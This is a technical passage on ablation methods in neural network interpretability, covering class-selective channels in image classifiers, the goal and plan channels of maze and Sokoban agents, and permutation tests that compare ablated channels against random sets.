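A random order treats all channels alike. To find out whether the channels that respond to a single class matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues gave each channel a selectivity index,

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. For a feature map, they first averaged the activation over the grid. The index is 0 for a channel with the same average on every class and 1 for a channel that is active on only one class. A channel that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$.

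They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with the resulting rise in test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network, so selectivity predicted almost none of the damage. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where ablating more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and warned that studying a network through its most selective units may mislead. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reported a similar pattern in 2023. In a fully trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, ablating channels in order from most to least selective reduced accuracy less than ablating them in random order.

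Pooling channels from different layers can reverse the correlation between selectivity and ablation damage. Selectivity rises towards the later layers, while Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers do more damage. Suppose two channels in an early layer have selectivity indices of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two channels in a late layer have indices of 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, ablating the more selective channel does more damage, but across all four channels the correlation is negative. Amjad and colleagues found this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in fully connected ReLU networks. With their own measure of selectivity, the relation to damage was generally positive when they ablated within one layer, but it disappeared or reversed when they pooled the layers.

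Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer and found a negative relation, mostly in the early layers and not in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks trained that way, so the training method may account for some of the disagreement.

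### Why a selective channel may be dispensable

Later layers may not depend on a selective channel, because other channels carry the same information or because the later layers give the channel very small weights. The channel's activation may also be tiny. A channel that averages 0.06 on dogs and 0.02 on everything else has the same selectivity index as one that averages 6 and 2, because the ratio cancels the scale. If the weights are equal, though, zeroing the first channel removes one hundredth as much from the next layer's input.

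Ablating a channel can have a small average effect even if the channel is very important for one class. A ReLU channel with an index of 1 is zero on every image outside its class, so zeroing it can affect only that class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, ablating it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, a limit that doesn't apply to a channel active on all classes. The loss, which Morcos and colleagues used for their correlations, has no fixed limit, but the damage is still confined to one image in a thousand. Low average damage from selective channels is therefore partly to be expected from the definition of the index, at least when there are many classes.

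Conversely, a channel can have zero selectivity and still be necessary for classification. Amjad and colleagues describe two channels that each take the value 0 or 1, where the image belongs to class A if the values differ and to class B if they match. Each channel is equally active on both classes, so its selectivity is zero. But the two together determine the class, so ablating either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

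The class selectivity index may also be modest for a channel that responds to a feature shared by several classes, such as a wheel detector that helps identify ambulances, tow trucks and many other vehicles. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that their result may not extend to selectivity for features.

### Damage to a single class

When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the per-class drops. If ablating a channel lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points in one of 1,000 classes and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by $40/1000 = 0.04$ percentage points.

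With 50 test images per class, those forty points are 20 images out of 50,000. Suppose the ablation also flips 1% of all answers at random, and each flip is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong. The net change from these roughly 500 flips has a standard deviation of about 22 images, enough to hide the loss of 20 in the overall score. Within the affected class, random flips would change only one image or none, so a loss of 20 out of 50 would be obvious.

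Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found damage of this kind in real networks. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify photographs of places into 365 classes. One channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in that layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

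Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. Each class had 200 test images. If an ablation flipped 4% of the answers at random, the unluckiest class would typically lose about 4 points. (Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet with only 50 images per class, where the same calculation gives about 10 points.) Losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large to explain this way. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, each a mixture of all the channels in the layer, and the worst class lost less than when they ablated single channels. The worst class was picked from the same number of classes in both cases, so the difference suggests that the damage comes from something particular to the channels.

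The classes most damaged by ablation also matched what the channels responded to. Ablating the waterfall channel did the most damage to the waterfall class, followed by fountains and hot springs. To test this systematically, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights. They then trained a predictor on the channels of three copies to identify, from a channel's responses, the class its ablation would damage most. The predictor was correct for 38 to 39% of the channels in the other two copies, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing among the 365 classes.

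The amount of damage is harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating selective channels does less harm to overall accuracy, but found that it does more harm to the worst affected class. They call selectivity a good predictor of this damage. A review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports a correlation of only about −0.22 and describes it as relatively weak. The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded drops as negative numbers. Some highly selective channels were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

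### Small groups of channels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class approach to small groups of channels. They used VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of place, and zeroed channels in its last convolutional layer, which has 512. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups, so chance patterns in the test images could not affect the ranking.

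The four channels that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. With all four removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a measure balanced so that guessing gives 50%.

| Channels zeroed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
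| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 channels are necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 channels most important for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

The 20 channels also matter for classes other than ski resorts. A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to about 255 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them, so the rest must have come from other classes. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that best matched a recognisable concept were important for many classes, which makes sense for a detector of snow or trees.

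Training affects how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced the largest class-specific losses and dropout of whole channels reduced them greatly. The dropout result fits its tendency to spread information over many components.

### Selectivity combined with activity

Because selectivity alone predicted damage poorly, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, also considered each unit's average activation. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each group into four by average activation. They measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average activation on the class and on other classes, which, unlike the index of Morcos and colleagues, depends on the scale of the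 activations.

They zeroed each of the 16 groups in turn and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes. In all four networks, the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Few other groups had much effect in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. The damage also varied widely between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from one AlexNet layer lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places, while the junco class never fell more than 60 places in any layer.

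Hayne and colleagues compared these results with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the class from a group of activations. Probes worked well on units that responded strongly to the class, but also on units that responded much more to other classes. Ablating the second group did not affect the network's ability to identify the class, so the network apparently did not need the information that the probes used in those units.

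The finding explains why selectivity alone is a weak predictor of damage, since only a few selective units are also active enough to matter. But Hayne and colleagues presented the pattern as heat maps of average damage, without a significance test in the main text. They also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage from ablating very active units may come from removing their constant level of activity. That can't explain the whole pattern, because ablating active but unselective groups did little damage in AlexNet and VGG16.

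### Hypotheses that an ablation can refute

All of these studies ablate channels in trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that such an experiment shows the effect of removing a unit from a network that learned to work with it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units.

To test that, they changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index $\bar{s}$ of the channels:

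$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\bar{s}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each setting. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

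So a network can classify images well with hardly any class-selective channels. An ordinary network may still depend on the selective channels it has, so this result is consistent with that of Zhou and colleagues. "Selectivity is unimportant" could mean that a network can learn to classify well without selective channels, which training without selectivity tests, or that a trained network does not depend on the ones it has, which ablation tests.

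In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also from 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argue that much of the confusion comes from hypotheses too vague to falsify. They start with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of" network function, which makes no definite prediction, and improve it in steps. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would not show that the network uses them. A better version predicts that ablating them lowers test accuracy. The strongest version specifies which images should be affected and by how much, predicting that ablating a curve-selective neuron will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity.

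The rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on features spread across many neurons. If so, ablating a direction that combines several neurons should do more damage than ablating any single neuron. Running both ablations can provide evidence against either hypothesis, whereas a fall in overall accuracy after one ablation is compatible with both.

Ablating the bed channel should reduce accuracy on images that contain beds, including those in classes other than bedrooms and youth hostels, but not on bedroom images where no bed is visible. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared the classes that lost accuracy with the images that most activated the channel, but they measured accuracy over whole classes and did not separate images with beds from those without.

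### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked a classifier's channels using one photograph of a Birman cat, then tested the ranking by removing channels on all the Birman test images. It reconstructed an image from each channel and ranked the channels by how much of each reconstruction was concentrated on the cat's tail. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of the correct class was 0.61 when the top-ranked channels were removed first, 0.88 when the bottom-ranked were removed first, and 0.83 for random orders.

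A ranking from a single image thus predicted damage on other images of the same breed. But the result covers one class, and without scores for other breeds it does not show that the channels are specific to Birmans. Removing 70% of the network's channels at random also did little damage. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) reported a similar result for Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, where removing the 74% of channels that ranked lowest at separating the classes did not reduce the precision score.

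*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated features instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. Suppressing one selected feature throughout the image lowered the aircraft classifier's raw output for the correct class by 0.098 on average over eight features, compared with almost zero for random features. No predictions changed, so the effect would not have appeared in accuracy.

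## Channels that carry goals and plans in game-playing networks

When a convolutional network plays a game on a grid, each position in a channel corresponds roughly to a place on the board. With a label such as "this channel marks the goal", a researcher can predict where the agent will go after they alter the channel, which is more specific than predicting a fall in accuracy. Two groups each labelled an agent's channels by inspecting their activations, then tested the labels by altering the channels. One group's agent looks for cheese in a maze, and the other's pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

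### A maze agent with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network receives a small colour image of a maze containing cheese and chooses an action at each step. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

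In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In a sample of about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers placed the cheese in different positions, looked for channels whose positive activations followed it, and picked 11 by eye.

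### Swapping activations between mazes

To test the label, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all 11 channels with activations from a different maze, a form of resample ablation. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The second swap, which changed the action in 11% of cases, is the control. Both swaps replace the same 11 channels with activations the network computed from another maze's walls, which may not fit with the 117 channels left alone, but only the first swap changes the position of the cheese. If the channels carried only that position, and the mismatch did no harm, the second swap would never change the action. Mini and colleagues conclude from the 11% that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through other features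 of the maze. Some of the 11% could also come from the mismatch.

The difference of 29 percentage points is therefore the best estimate of the effect of the cheese's position. If the two percentages came from independent samples, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{200}} \approx 0.041,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 37 points.

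If both swaps used the same 200 mazes, a paired analysis would be more accurate. Let $b$ be the number of mazes where only the different-place swap changed the action, and $c$ the number where only the same-place swap did. The standard error is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The percentages correspond to 80 and 22 mazes, so $b - c = 58$, but they don't determine $b + c$. The interval would be 23 to 35 points if all 22 mazes were among the 80, and 20 to 38 if none were. The paired counts would not change the conclusion, but they could help explain the 11%. A large overlap would suggest that the agent's options were nearly tied in those 22 mazes, so that almost any disturbance changed its choice.

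The 40% does not measure the share of decisions that depend on these channels, because the action should stay the same when the new cheese position lies in the same direction from the decision square as the old one. The agent also ignores the cheese in some mazes. Even when the action changes, it may not be a step towards the new position. In most of the example mazes where the swapped activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent went to the top right.

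A second measurement gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square.

| Channels replaced | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Small averages are unsurprising because many squares are in corridors with only one sensible move. But the same-place swap caused 70% as much change as the random one, which is a lot for channels that are supposed to carry only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They also warn that they may have selected channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions.

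That selection could explain why the labelled channels had more effect than random ones. It explains the gap between 0.88% and 1.26% less convincingly, because the same 11 channels produced both figures. The gap has no standard error, so it is hard to say how much of it is noise. The written procedure also generates a new source maze for each channel. If the researchers followed it literally, the random swap could have given the network activations for 11 different cheese positions at once, which never happens on a normal maze.

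### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the agent by manually setting one activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5 and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. They had tuned this value on a single maze. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the location that corresponded to the edited activation, although some locations were hard to steer it to.

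To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Each maze has exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The score for a target is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along that path,

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. The difference matters more on long paths because the probabilities multiply. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking to the target without a wrong step, and a score of 0.695 means 2.6%.

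Placing real cheese on the target square steered the agent better than either edit. If the cheese influenced the agent only through the 11 channels, editing them should have worked about as well, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. They are probably right, but a single activation set by hand only crudely imitates the pattern real cheese produces, which could explain some of the shortfall. Copying all 11 grids from a run with cheese on the target square would distinguish between the two explanations.

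They also intervened on the whole layer, which avoided choosing channels. They recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese while the agent was at its starting square, then subtracted the difference wherever the agent was in the maze. At the starting square, this reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese by construction, so only the other squares test the method. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. A difference computed in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, which suggests that the layer represents the cheese's location largely independently of the walls. However, the subtraction only approximated hiding the cheese, and in at least one maze it had a different effect.

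### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player has to plan ahead because boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays levels with four boxes. They presented a revised version at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

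Unlike the maze agent, this network is recurrent, so it carries state from one move to the next. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 represent the movements of boxes, 10 represent the movements of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 represent the next action, 8 mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

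A strong activation at a square in a box-right channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second crossing in a long-term channel until the first is over.

### Ablating only the stored state

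Mean ablation was too destructive to test this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of all channels with their means at the start of every move, the agent solved no levels. It might have failed because it lost its plan or because it could not work with the artificial values.

They therefore used a milder ablation that removes only what a group of channels has accumulated over several moves. Before each move:

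1. Take the image of the board from one move earlier.
2. Run the network on that image with an empty memory, meaning that every stored value is zero.
3. Write the resulting activations into the group of channels under test and leave the stored state of the other channels as it is.
4. Let the agent process the current image and choose its move.

This ablation is partial because the channels keep what the network can compute in one step from the previous image, but lose what it had built up before that. The replacement values are also closer to normal than a mean or zero would be, because the network computed them itself from a position in the same level, just as it does after the first image of any episode that starts with an empty memory. The combination of channels can still be abnormal, because the altered channels may be inconsistent with others that retain traces of the old plan.

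Ablating the 59 path channels in this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Part of this difference could be due to the first group being larger, so Taufeeque and colleagues also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

These percentages are probably relative drops, not percentage points. The table of results describes them as drops "compared to the original network". In the mean ablation experiment, moreover, the researchers report a drop of 100% when the agent solved no levels. The intact network solves only 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, so a fall in percentage points could not have exceeded 76.6. With that figure as the baseline, the two readings give these solve rates:

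| Stored state ablated | Reported drop | Solve rate if the drop is relative | Solve rate if it is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32.5% | 19.0% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45.0% | 35.3% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 68.6% | 66.1% |

On either reading, the path channels matter much more than the same number of other channels. This contrast is unlikely to be due to the choice of levels, since even with only 200 levels in each condition, the gap between solve rates of 45.0% and 68.6% would be nearly five standard errors. The random choice of path channels adds separate noise, which can't be estimated from a single subset.

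### Changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the agent's next action. They tested this on 10,000 transitions, or single moves, and measured how often the edit produced the alternative action they had targeted.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole grid | 99.7 ± 0.2% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4% |
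| Box and agent movement | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| Box movement only | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2 ± 2.1% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are the least informative about planning, because those channels lie just before the output. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative because they represent the plan itself. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they influence the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was.

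Edits based on linear probes scored 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the probes using channels that correlate with the plan but do not influence the action.

The paper does not define the plus-minus figures in this comparison, although it gives 95% confidence intervals for another test. The figures are too wide to be 95% intervals for 10,000 independent transitions, which would be about ±0.6 points at 88.1% and ±1.0 at 53.2%. Moves from the same level are not independent, and either this or a smaller number of usable transitions could explain the extra width.

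In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two competing plans into the agent's stored state. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and started the agent with both routes drawn in its path channels, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it took the shorter one. The agent seems to prefer a route that it can complete soon and with strong activations, whatever its total length. This is only one level, but the researchers could make the agent choose the worse route, which is a more demanding prediction to test than a fall in the solve rate.

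To study how the network settles on one route, Taufeeque and colleagues set to zero the weights that connect the box-down and box-right channels. In a level with two equally good routes, the intact network soon suppressed one of them, but without those connections both remained active. Ablating a channel would not have shown this, because it removes the route along with its influence on competing routes.

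### Four more Sokoban networks

These ablations and edits all used one trained network. To see whether its structure was typical, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. They labelled a channel if it predicted a type of movement with an AUC above 0.95. The AUC is the chance that the channel ranks a random square where the movement occurs above a random square where it does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

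The automatic method is imperfect. On the original network, it found all four of the channels that spread the next action over the grid and three of the four that mark it at the agent's square. Its box and agent labels matched the hand-made ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. In the four new networks, the method identified between 28 and 36 box and agent channels, including short-term and long-term ones. The weights that extend a path from square to square had a similar pattern in all the networks, and most networks also had the pattern that lets one direction suppress the others.

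The check therefore supports the claim that training tends to produce path channels. It does not show how much the new networks depend on those channels, because it compared labels and weights instead of repeating the stored-state ablation.

### Which claims the interventions support

The Sokoban ablation supports the claim that the path channels' stored state is necessary to the agent. If the reported drop is relative, it is the quantity that Barez and colleagues call necessity, with a value of 0.576. The maze experiment has no equivalent figure because its score counts changed actions. That score shows that the 11 channels influence the agent's decisions, but it does not measure how often the agent would still reach the cheese if the channels carried no information about it.

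Ablating the other 37 Sokoban channels also tests whether the path channels are sufficient. With only the path channels retaining information from earlier moves, the agent kept 89.5% of its solve rate, so they are nearly sufficient as a memory. This doesn't show that the agent can do without the other 37, which include the channels that pass the next action to the output, because the ablation still lets them compute that action from recent information. The hand-made edits in both studies support a different kind of sufficiency, that changing the channels can redirect the agent.

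There is less evidence on specificity. The maze study separates the position of the cheese from other features of the maze, and the Sokoban study separates path channels from other channels, but neither comparison shows that an ablation damages only one behaviour. Easy Sokoban levels would make a useful control, since the intact agent solves 99.3% of the least difficult set. If the path channels mainly store long plans, ablating their stored state should do much less harm on these levels.

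It is unclear how much either network relies on any single channel. Editing channel 55 can redirect the maze agent, but the swaps replaced all 11 channels together, so they do not show how much the agent normally relies on channel 55. The Sokoban network has several channels for each direction, and some may be able to substitute for others.

Taufeeque and colleagues informally describe a few single-channel ablations. Ablating one channel that combines several paths made solutions slightly longer on some levels. Ablating another, which responds to targets, changed the outcome or the play on 18 of 20 levels. This second channel is among the 37 whose stored states were ablated together, which reduced the solve rate by only 10.5%. A channel can therefore matter a lot for the current move while storing little that the agent needs later.

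## Comparison with randomly chosen channels

Ablating a group of channels usually does some damage, whatever those channels do. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed a random 126 of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in the language model Qwen3-8B. (Their neurons are single rows or columns of a weight matrix, and each outputs one number per token.) The model's score on a set of maths problems fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 82%. If someone had labelled those neurons "maths neurons" beforehand, the result would have seemed to confirm that they were specific to maths.

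A researcher who claims that some channels are special has to compare them with other channels of the same network. The effect of ablation varies between random sets of channels, so one set is not enough. Researchers usually ablate hundreds of random sets and see where the effect of ablating the tested channels falls among the results.

### Building the null distribution

The null hypothesis is that the tested channels do no more damage than a set drawn at random from the same pool. To test it for a set $S$ of $k$ channels:

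1. Ablate $S$ and record the effect.
2. Draw $k$ channels at random from the same layer, with similar activation sizes where possible.
3. Ablate them with the same replacement method on the same trials, and record the effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ random effects, which form the null distribution.
5. Count the random sets that did at least as much damage as $S$. Call this number $b$.

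Matching the random sets to $S$ in size and layer rules out both as explanations for a difference in damage. Ablating more channels tends to do more damage, so when Taufeeque and colleagues compared their Sokoban path channels with the 37 other channels, they also ablated only 37 of the path channels. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers do more damage, so if $S$ spans several layers, each random set should take the same number of channels from each layer as $S$ does.

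The permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

The p-value for a tested channel set $S$ is $p = (b+1)/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number of those that do at least as much damage as $S$. The added one counts $S$ itself. If the null hypothesis is true, $S$ is just another random set, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ sets. With 19 random sets, $S$ would do the most damage by luck one time in 20. The formula correctly gives $p = 1/20$ in that case, whereas $b/N$ would give zero, implying that luck could never produce the result.

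With $N$ random sets, the p-value therefore cannot be lower than $1/(N+1)$, however extreme the effect is. The minimum is 1/501, or about 0.0020, for 500 sets, 1/321, or about 0.0031, for 320 sets, and 1/6, or about 0.17, for five sets.

This p-value treats the choice of channels as random and the inputs as fixed. Determining whether the effect would recur on new inputs requires a test over trials. The argument for adding one also assumes that the researcher did not choose $S$ based on its damage on the same trials. The most damaging of 200 channels will do more damage on those trials than most random channels, even if all the differences are noise.

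### 500 random sets in a denoising network

In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) ran this kind of test on a convolutional network that removes noise from images, which is the basic operation of many image generators. They showed the network 35 colour illusions, each containing two regions of identical colour that look different to people because of their surroundings.

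For each of the 512 channels in one layer near the middle of the network, they computed how much more strongly the channel responded to one region than to the other. They divided the average difference by its standard deviation over the pictures, a ratio known as Cohen's $d$. The ratio was at least 0.5 in absolute value for 140 channels. Zeroing all 140 reduced the difference between the two regions in a later layer by 43.8%. This difference is a signal inside the network and does not measure the quality of the image the network produces.

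They then zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels in the same layer. This reduced the difference by 4.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6%. The middle 95% of reductions ranged from −21.4% to 28.2%, where a negative value means that the difference grew. The reported p-value of 0.008 corresponds to three random sets that reduced the difference by at least as much as the tested set if one is added to both the count and the number of sets ($4/501 \approx 0.008$), or to four sets without that correction.

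Ranka and Chopra also report a z-score of 2.70, the distance between the tested effect and the random mean in standard deviations. Their own figures give a different value:

$$z = \frac{43.8 - 4.7}{12.6} \approx 3.1.$$

The paper also reports that the tested effect is 8.3 times the random mean, but $43.8/4.7$ is 9.3. The ratio of 8.3 and the random mean of 4.7% would both be right if the tested reduction were about 39%. The same comparison splits the tested channels into groups of 104 and 81, for a total of 185, while the groups elsewhere in the paper have 84 and 56 channels, for a total of 140. The comparison may have used an earlier selection of channels. If that selection had 185 channels, random sets of 140 would be too small to be a fair control.

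The rank is safer than the z-score because it doesn't assume that the random effects follow a normal distribution. If they did, a z-score of 3.1 would imply that about one random set in 1,000 does as much damage. The p-value implies three or four in 500, so the null distribution appears to have more extreme values than a normal distribution. The count is imprecise, though, since three in 500 is compatible with a true share between about 0.1% and 1.7%.

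The same study shows why the random sets must match the tested set in number. Ranka and Chopra repeated the test with stricter cut-offs for $d$, and at the strictest only four channels remained. Zeroing these reduced the difference by 3.5%, which is less than an average random set of 140 channels achieved. Against random sets of four channels, however, it was unusual, with $p = 0.025$. (They tried six cut-offs, so one result at this level is weak evidence.)

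The main weakness is that Ranka and Chopra selected the 140 channels and measured the damage on the same 35 pictures. When they selected the channels on 34 pictures and tested them on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%, which is within the range that covers 95% of the random sets. The median and the range are not strictly comparable, because the median is over single pictures and the range describes averages over all 35. The reduction was also positive for 32 of the 35 pictures. A fair comparison would score the random sets on the held-out pictures too. Until someone does that, 0.008 probably overstates how unusual these channels are.

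A second claim in the paper has a much weaker control. Ranka and Chopra argue that the illusion-sensitive channels in the later layer have little influence on the final image. When they started from lightly noised pictures, zeroing these channels changed the image 9 to 14% less than zeroing random channels did. But the random baseline was the average of only five sets of channels at each noise level. Even if zeroing the illusion-sensitive channels had changed the image less than zeroing any of the five random sets, the p-value for that comparison could not have been lower than 0.17.

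### A few random sets with very large effects

A z-score is misleading if a few random sets do far more damage than the rest. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, encountered this problem in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on program code. Wilam searched the 147,456 neurons in the model's MLP blocks for those that respond to each Python construct, such as the `for` loop.

For each neuron, Wilam took the average activation on prompts that use the construct, subtracted the average on prompts where the same word appears in another role, such as inside a comment, and divided by the neuron's ordinary spread to put all neurons on one scale. The 5% of neurons with the largest values are the construct's carriers. Wilam zeroed them and measured the rise in loss at positions where the construct's grammar determines the next token. Sixteen constructs had such positions.

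| Tokens seen in training | Median extra loss compared with the random mean | Constructs above the random mean | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

At the two later checkpoints, the damage from ablating random sets had a long-tailed distribution. Most sets did little damage, but a few happened to include neurons on which the model depends heavily. Wilam found that the spread kept growing with more draws, so it was not stable enough to use as a unit of measurement.

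Suppose 99% of random sets raise the loss by about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1% raise it by 5. The tested set raises it by 0.40. A researcher who draws 20 random sets will probably see none of the extreme ones and will calculate a z-score of 17.5. With 200 draws, two of them extreme, the standard deviation rises to about 0.49 and the z-score falls to 0.6. The permutation p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 draws and 3/201, or 0.015, with 200. It depends only on the order of the effects, so the exact size of the two extreme effects does not matter.

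Wilam therefore counted the constructs whose carriers exceeded the mean of the random sets. If carriers were no different from random neurons, about half should exceed it. Fourteen of 16 did, which would be very unlikely under that assumption (p = 0.002). The test is cautious because a long tail raises the mean above the typical random set, so a random set has a less than even chance of exceeding it. However, the test treats the constructs as independent, and their carriers overlap.

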